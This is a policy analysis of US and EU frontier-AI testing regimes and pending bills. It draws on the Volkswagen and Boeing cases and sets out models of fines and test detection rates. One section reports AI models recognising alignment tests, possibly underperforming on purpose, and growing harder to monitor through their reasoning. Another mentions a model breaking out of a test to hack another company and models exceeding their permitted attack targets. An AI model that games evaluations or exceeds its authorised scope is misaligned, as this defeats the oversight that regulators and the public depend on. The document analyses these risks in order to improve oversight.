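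Voluntary testing relies on deterrence only in a loose sense. Fear of a sanction probably influences large developers, but no rule attaches the sanction to skipping an assessment, and nobody can confidently estimate how large or likely it is. The arrangement looks more like bargaining between developers and a government that is both a powerful customer and a regulator. It should work best on companies with much to lose from the US government's disfavor, and worst on a foreign developer that sells nothing to it.

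### Informal review or a statute

Speed is the best argument for the informal approach. The administration finished its framework two months after signing an order, while the European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Officials responded to new hacking abilities without waiting for Congress to define them. They can also raise the secret threshold as models improve, whereas the EU has not yet updated its compute threshold.

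Cooperation may also produce better tests, because a company that expects a fine for every flaw might hand over only what the law requires. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for their research. But Anthropic made this offer just as it was getting its model back, so the episode is weak evidence that friendly relations alone would have led to the offer.

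A developer has little protection from a bad decision by US officials. If they wrongly believe that a model is dangerous, the developer's main remedy is to persuade them otherwise. A company can appeal against a fine from the European Commission, but a White House request gives a court no formal decision to review. Even a formal export-control directive is hard to challenge, because most decisions under export-control law are exempt from ordinary court review.

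Unpredictability also harms customers. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) argues that the June directive undermined the administration's effort to sell American AI abroad, and calls for a more coherent and transparent policy. A foreign hospital that built its software on Fable 5 would have lost the model overnight for reasons that neither it nor Anthropic fully knew. Such a customer might reasonably choose a weaker model that no government could switch off.

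Secrecy also favours the largest developers. Birch can send executives to the White House, read the framework and ask the NSA about a model it is still training, while Alder may have to guess whether its model is covered and find out only when someone calls to ask for a delay. The list of trusted partners could create a similar gap among customers, because a government-approved bank can use the strongest model to repair its software while a smaller competitor waits. Publishing the procedure and the criteria for choosing partners would remove much of this advantage without revealing the test questions.

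## American laws and bills that penalise release without assessment

A statute can set out publicly what the federal voluntary framework keeps secret. The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly punish developers for failing to publish required information or for publishing false information. Some federal proposals would go further and punish them for releasing a model that no official or licensed assessor had examined.

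### The three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses, and any restrictions on them, before or when it deploys the model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

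Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only large developers can be penalised. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Birch, the larger hypothetical developer, earns in little more than an hour. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious safety incident, or doesn't follow its own framework.

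SB 53 penalises a developer for not testing a model mainly when the developer promised the test in its framework, because breaking the framework is a listed violation and failing to test is not. Vague wording that would protect a company from the FTC would probably protect it here too. The developer must still write something, because the law lists subjects that the framework must cover.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text close to SB 53. The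 law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general will enforce the law.

The ban would have given developers a strong reason to test their models, even though it didn't require testing. A company that had never looked for a danger would have struggled to argue that the risk was reasonable. The ban's weakness was that nobody could say in advance how much risk was unreasonable. California had already had the same argument over a similar ban in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

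Illinois followed with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

Legislators have practical reasons to penalise bad disclosure before bad testing. An attorney general can prove that a report is missing by looking at a website, but proving that a test was inadequate requires an agreed standard for a good one. AEI also argues that disclosure is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a list of tests into a statute, but a weaker one against letting an agency set and update the tests, as several federal bills propose.

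### A ban on release outside a federal programme

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. Its ban is the plainest of any of the bills. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they take part in a federal testing programme and hand over whatever the programme requests, including code, training data and weights. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

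The Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, would have to start the programme within 90 days of enactment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists what the tests would look for, including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a model deceives people to pursue a hidden goal. Some of the tests would be classified.

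The ban covers developers that stay outside the programme. The bill sets no pass mark, so if Birch enrols, hands over its weights and does terribly in the tests, it can still release the model. The sponsors seem to have meant the programme as a first step, because the Energy Department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki.

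S. 2938 sets a minimum daily fine, while most American proposals cap the daily amount. A cap of $1 million would not deter Birch. Under S. 2938 a court could impose more than the minimum, but a developer would have little basis for predicting the amount.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, says every large frontier developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by CAISI. A state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that the verifier found too dangerous to release, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion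 piece that supports the draft. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, also from Trahan's office, says CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its core as a separate bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it:

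- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model before or at deployment, including any risk assessments and their results, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A **large frontier developer** has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does, and report to the government every three months on the risks of using its models internally.
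- A **very large frontier developer** has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety work continuously.

The penalty for violating most of these duties is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that neglected five duties at once could owe up to $5 million a day. Federal and state attorneys general could also seek an injunction, a court order to comply. The injunction is probably the greater threat to a company like Birch, because a judge might forbid sales until the company produced the missing report.

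One clause bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so filing it does not require any assessment of the model. The penalty for not filing it is $10,000 a day.

The verifier's assessment isn't a condition of release either. The verifier examines the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and reports at least once every six months. Birch could receive a report in January, launch a new model in February and not get the verifier's opinion of it until July. An attentive verifier would look sooner, since it can choose to report more often and can demand access to records and staff at any time.

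The bill treats a model as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. On simple arithmetic, a model that would bring benefits worth $50 billion and had a 2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $20 billion. Many people would reject a one-in-fifty chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits, and a verifier might too, but the definition doesn't require it to. No one has a reliable way to estimate the expected benefits or the expected loss for a new model.

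Stronger powers would apply in an emergency. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. Renewing a suspension would require a fresh finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

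The bill would have given developers far more protection than Anthropic had in June, when an export-control directive took its newest models off the market. It would also have made these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still give another reason, such as keeping the technology from foreigners.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only one line, in the Act's definitions, creates the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to write the rules on frameworks, license the verifiers and define a "substantial" change to a model. The Under Secretary would have 180 days for each task. The largest developers would need a verifier one year after the first one with spare capacity was licensed. If the office used all its time, this requirement would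 start at least 18 months after enactment, and the Act sets no fallback date if no suitable verifier applies.

The Under Secretary could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a threshold that can only go up may eventually miss dangerous models.

Trahan revised the bill in November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she has said they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the current bills, with no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on licensed verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models.

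### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full approval system for advanced models, with private verifiers assessing them. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them everywhere.

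Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also impose civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

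The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke out of a test and hacked another company, as OpenAI's model did to Hugging Face, the victim would have a clearer claim against the developer.

CAISI could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill addresses such research more directly than any other in Congress, and it would apply during development, which a check at release would come too late to affect.

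They see timing as the draft's biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, routine testing would begin in September 2028.

| Bill | Who tests? | Standard | Power to block | Penalty | Timing | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | The department's tests, with no pass mark | Only for developers outside the programme | At least $1 million a day | Programme starts within 90 days | No override |
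| FRONTIER Act | The developer, plus licensed verifiers for the largest | July text: benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Emergency orders | July text: up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | July text: verifiers a year after the first suitable licence | July: overrides state frontier laws. November: keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed verifiers | Set through the new regulator's evaluations | No release without approval | An unapproved model stays off the market | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Keeps stronger laws |
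| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Government safety standards | Commerce Secretary can block release | Civil penalties, and liability to third parties | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | Keeps stronger laws |

None of these bills had become law by early December, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

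### One release under three bills

Suppose the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills are all fully in force, and Birch plans to launch a model on Monday. On the Thursday before, its own tests show that the model can break into the control software of power stations. Birch's engineers add a filter that they believe will stop customers from misusing this ability, but a red team would need 30 days to check it.

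Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Birch can publish its results without the details that would help an attacker, and launch on Monday. If Birch's verifier determines that the danger is imminent, the verifier has to tell the Commerce Secretary within three days, and the Secretary can suspend the model. If the verifier only doubts the filter, it can put its doubts in the next report, which may be months away.

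Under the MONITOR Act, Birch can't launch on Monday without prior approval, and officials who know the filter hasn't been checked are unlikely to give it. Birch waits for the red team and loses €600 million. If the filter turns out to work, the delay was a false block, though nobody could have known on Thursday that the filter worked.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have tested the model before Birch's own staff used it. They might have found the hacking ability months earlier, leaving time to check the filter without delaying the launch. If they missed it too, the Secretary could still block the release on Friday. The drawback is that Birch's engineers would have had to wait for the evaluators to finish before using the model.

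The bills would differ more for Alder, the smaller hypothetical developer. Suppose Alder trained an equally capable model but had spent only $800 million on AI development over three years. The July FRONTIER text would put it in the lowest tier, which requires no auditor or verifier, even though its model could do the same damage to a power station.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

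The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, found that this could displace all three state laws on frontier AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its override was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

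The July bill would have overridden state law more narrowly. It would have stopped states from adding requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but would have left in place general laws, rules for the companies and people who use AI, and laws protecting children.

Senate negotiators were working on their own bipartisan bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it within a week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would impose a duty of care (a general obligation to act with reasonable caution), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators evidently found it harder to agree than Gold's report suggested, because by December the SAFE AI Act was the only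 bipartisan proposal among the leading bills.

A single national rule spares developers from writing different reports for different states, and it covers a company wherever its customers are. The danger is that Congress could override working state laws in exchange for federal duties that start much later. The July FRONTIER text gave large developers a year from enactment to publish their frameworks. If the override had taken effect immediately, California's requirement to publish a framework could have lapsed up to a year before the federal one began.

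The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September, asking Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and binding standards set by the government rather than the companies.

Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in October and drew a backlash over safety. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of it. By December, the three newest bills all left stronger state laws in place.

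### Who should do the testing

Supporters of private verifiers argue that the government can't just run the tests because good ones don't exist yet, and that competition would give verifiers a reason to invent them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* predicts that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and that the Commerce Department will revoke the licences of those that do biased or careless work. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this model, calls for verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

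Developers would avoid a slow verifier, but they might also avoid a strict one. The July FRONTIER text includes conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this, and it requires the verifier to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved had inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The threat of losing a licence would work well for common failures, but for a disaster that might happen once in 20 years, a lenient verifier could earn good money for a long time before anyone discovered that its work was poor.

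Government testers don't depend on developers for business, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons. But they answer to politicians, and a developer that had fallen out with the White House might not trust them to be fair. In 2024, before any of the current proposals, a bipartisan group of senators introduced S. 5616, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which would have put a federal testing office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

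Capacity is a problem for both approaches. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a separate proposal that would let a model go on sale if CAISI's review ran past its deadline. The institute concludes that such a review binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. The SAFE AI Act would have the same weakness if a release could go ahead whenever the Secretary had not objected in time. Under the MONITOR Act, a shortage of assessors would instead keep models off the market.

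The institute also points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. If each laboratory released four models a year, CAISI would have 20 to review. At 30 days each, it would review one or two at a time on average, and more when rivals launched close together, as they often do. That seems manageable with the $100 million a year that the June draft offered, provided the agency could hire the people. Testing every model before internal use would add work, and a private industry might then be easier to expand than CAISI.

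A mix of government testing and private verification is probably best. CAISI could test for weapons and hacking abilities, where secrets matter and a mistake could be disastrous, while private verifiers could check whether a company followed its own procedures throughout the year. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours private verifiers, wants the government to keep its own strong ability to measure what models can do.

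## Honest submissions and informative tests

Officials and private verifiers can test only what the developer submits, and they rely on the developer for much of what they know about it. A penalty works well against a developer that submits nothing and less well against one that submits a misleading file, and it hardly helps when a test misses a danger.

A misleading submission is harder to notice than a missing one because it looks complete. So Birch, the larger invented developer, had a 90 per cent chance of a penalty for submitting nothing, but only 20 per cent for leaving out an alarming result.

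If Birch submits on time, reports everything and uses the best available tests, and the tests still miss a flaw, Birch has broken no rule and its expected penalty is zero. A legislature could fine developers whenever an approved model turned out to be dangerous. That would encourage them to pay for better tests, but they can't buy tests that haven't been developed yet. A penalty can help indirectly by forcing a developer to give testers more time and access, as the EU's rules for evaluators do.

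### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars kept within the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, during the test but emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. Volkswagen had submitted every model and had each one certified, so a rule against skipping the assessment would not have prevented the cheating.

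Regulators had help discovering this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 the engineers reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, were far above the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. In August 2015 one of its employees, against instructions, told a Californian official what the software did. The company formally admitted it in September, after regulators had made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

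In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. With buybacks, repairs and lawsuits, the scandal cost it more than €30 billion, and two employees went to prison in the United States. The law had allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the first 482,000 cars identified. But Volkswagen later said it had expected a manageable fine, because the largest earlier American penalty of this kind was $100 million. The high maximum had little effect because the company judged the risk by past cases and didn't expect anyone to check.

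American regulators responded by adding tests under conditions they don't announce in advance. The EU introduced tests on real roads, which it had been preparing before the scandal. Since September 2020 it has also required national authorities to recheck cars already on sale, and the Commission can order recalls and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Volkswagen deceived officials who ran a test, but in Boeing's case officials had left much of the checking to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything itself.

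The 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's input. During development Boeing made the system much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but two of the company's pilots withheld this from the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots needed. The group left MCAS out of its report, and it was also missing from airlines' manuals and training. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator sessions.

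The public learned about MCAS because Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. A faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS on both flights. Regulators then grounded the MAX, and in the United States the grounding lasted 20 months.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the government. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal fine, and most of the rest compensated airlines. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged, and a judge dismissed the case against the company in November 2025.

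In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now review a new critical safety feature before delegating the checks to the manufacturer, and manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems, and penalises managers who pressure staff working on the FAA's behalf. An internal Boeing survey in 2016 had found that 39 per cent of such staff felt potential undue pressure.

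### Making it riskier to mislead

With a 20 per cent chance of being caught, Birch would not report the alarming result even if it faced the EU's maximum fine, which is €900 million for a company of its size. Legislators could set a higher maximum fine for false information than for a late file, and could also make detection more likely.

Suppose officials recheck a random share r of all submissions in full, and a recheck gives a 90 per cent chance that Birch pays for its omission. Since reporting the result would cost Birch €400 million, it will be honest if

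(0.9r + 0.2(1 − r)) × €900 million > €400 million,

which requires r to be about 35 per cent. If developers submit 20 models a year, officials need to recheck seven. They also have to choose them without warning and ask questions the developer hasn't prepared for, because repeating the submitted tests would have cleared every Volkswagen.

Employees can reveal an omission with much less effort, since some of them already know about it. But a rule against dismissing whistleblowers may not be enough to persuade someone who owns millions of dollars of the company's shares to speak. The Securities and Exchange Commission, an American financial regulator, deals with this by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. For AI, the reward might have to depend on how serious the omission is rather than on the size of the fine, so that employees have a reason to speak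 before the launch instead of waiting for the fine to grow.

The best evidence on choosing and paying assessors comes from a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Normally a factory hired and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just under the limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

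The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Measuring smoke is also routine work that many auditors are qualified to do, while few people can test a frontier model. Random assignment would still work with five competent assessors, but it would make little difference if there were only one.

### Independence without payment

An assessor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine. It also announces that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic offered this access voluntarily, so it can presumably withdraw it.

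Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a company might have to decline to audit it.

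METR has nevertheless published unwelcome verdicts. In May 2026 it concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's use of a staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR more access later in the year, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But Gyges's point about authority still holds. A developer that tolerates criticism today may stop tolerating it when a verdict threatens a valuable launch, and a legal right of access would matter then.

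### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Few outsiders have seen so much inside a frontier developer, though the assessment wasn't a test of one model before release. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

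METR could publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It could also say that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms. The agreement let METR disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers can't check whether that evidence supports the estimate.

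Before METR reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. An assessor with a legal right to the data could have insisted on finishing the check.

The access was still useful. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public wording was more reassuring than the private wording, though not false. METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but found it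 plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the missing material could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

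That request seems reasonable. Commercial secrecy justifies keeping evidence from competitors, but it is a weak reason to keep it from a public body that can protect secrets. A law could give a regulator the unredacted report and the public a shorter one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to publish more. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and she argues that researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements. If only the regulator saw the full report, it could check that company's claim, but other scientists couldn't improve the method.

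### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests. An AI model may learn in training to distinguish a test from ordinary use without its developer intending this or knowing how it affects the results, so an honest developer can submit a model whose test results are misleading.

Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and Apollo Research couldn't rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Forkast, a technology news site, reports that in 2026 Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast puts the figure for GPT-6 Astra at 41.1 per cent when the model reasoned at length.

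These percentages are based on what a model writes while it reasons. A lower figure could mean that the model recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised them without writing that it had. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that the model behaved differently. But OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and that deliberate underperformance in a test can go undetected. According to Forkast, the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams have publicly expressed deep concern about this decline. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, has warned that monitoring of written reasoning could stop working altogether if developers let models do much more of their reasoning in a form people can't read.

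After its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after GPT-6 Astra's launch, the company updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on test awareness.

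If a model never fails in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because a model that failed that often would pass all 100 about one time in twenty. This upper limit holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

### Little time and limited access

Outside testers often see only a small part of what a developer knows. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and ran a few of its own tests. It based its preliminary assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

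In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions. Such a review can reveal a bad argument in the report but is unlikely to reveal a result the company left out.

METR got better terms for an earlier report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tested internal models and could read their reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement.

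### How much a clearance is worth

The value of a passed test depends on how many dangerous models there were to begin with and how many of them the test catches. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous, and the test catches half of those. It never raises a false alarm, so it clears all 950 safe models along with 25 dangerous ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

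25 / 975 = 2.6%,

down from 5 per cent before the test. In general, if s is the share of dangerous models and d is the detection rate, the chance is

s(1 − d) / (1 − sd).

| Share of submitted models that are dangerous | Test catches 20% | Test catches 50% | Test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 2.4% |

A model that passed the best test in the bottom row is three times as likely to be dangerous as one that passed the worst test in the top row. As models become more capable and the share of dangerous ones rises, tests have to improve for a clearance to mean the same as before.

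A test catches fewer dangerous models when some of them recognise it and behave well during it. If 40 per cent of dangerous models do this on a test that would otherwise catch 90 per cent, it catches only 54 per cent. If 5 per cent of all models are dangerous, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous then rises from 0.5 to 2.4 per cent.

A short test has a similar effect. Suppose testers have a 5 per cent chance of finding a given danger on each day they look. They will find it within ten days about 40 per cent of the time, and within 30 days about 79 per cent. The longer test would cut the chance that a cleared model is dangerous from about 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Real testers don't work at a steady rate, though, and extra days are useless if the model behaves safely in every test they know how to run.

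### False confidence and monitoring after release

Some critics of pre-market assessment argue that a weak test is worse than none because it clears some dangerous models, people take less care with a model that has passed, and the extra harm outweighs the harm that the test prevented. The first premise is plainly true, and the second is plausible for a hospital or a bank that can't examine a model itself.

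The third objection depends on the test's detection rate. If a test catches half of the dangerous models, total harm rises only if each one it misses does more than twice the damage it would have done without a clearance. If the test catches one in five, anything over 25 per cent more damage is enough. The objection is therefore much stronger against a superficial test with an impressive certificate than against a good test. A certificate that listed the dangers tested, how many days the testing took and what access the testers had would also give buyers less reason to relax.

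Supporters can reply that monitoring after release will correct a mistaken clearance, and it can when the harm is frequent, visible and fairly small, such as bad medical advice. A regulator can then collect reports, order a repair and withdraw the clearance. But OpenAI's admission about GPT-6 Astra suggests that some kinds of monitoring are getting harder too. Forkast reports that a monitor can learn more from the model's actions alone than from its predecessor's, but less from its reasoning. Monitors may therefore have to rely increasingly on what a model does, and they may detect a problem only after the model has done the harm.

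Officials also have to act on what monitoring finds. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA warned pilots about the fault and estimated that without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal MAX crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX also crashed.

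## Proportionality as a legal test

Longer tests, more rechecks and larger fines would stop some dangerous releases, but they would also burden developers whose models are safe. EU law limits such burdens through the principle of proportionality. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action must not exceed what is necessary to achieve the aims of the treaties.

The Court of Justice gave the usual test in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a challenge to an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. It has three parts:

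1. **Suitability:** the measure must help to achieve a legitimate aim.
2. **Necessity:** if several measures would work, the legislature must choose the least burdensome.
3. **Balance:** the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

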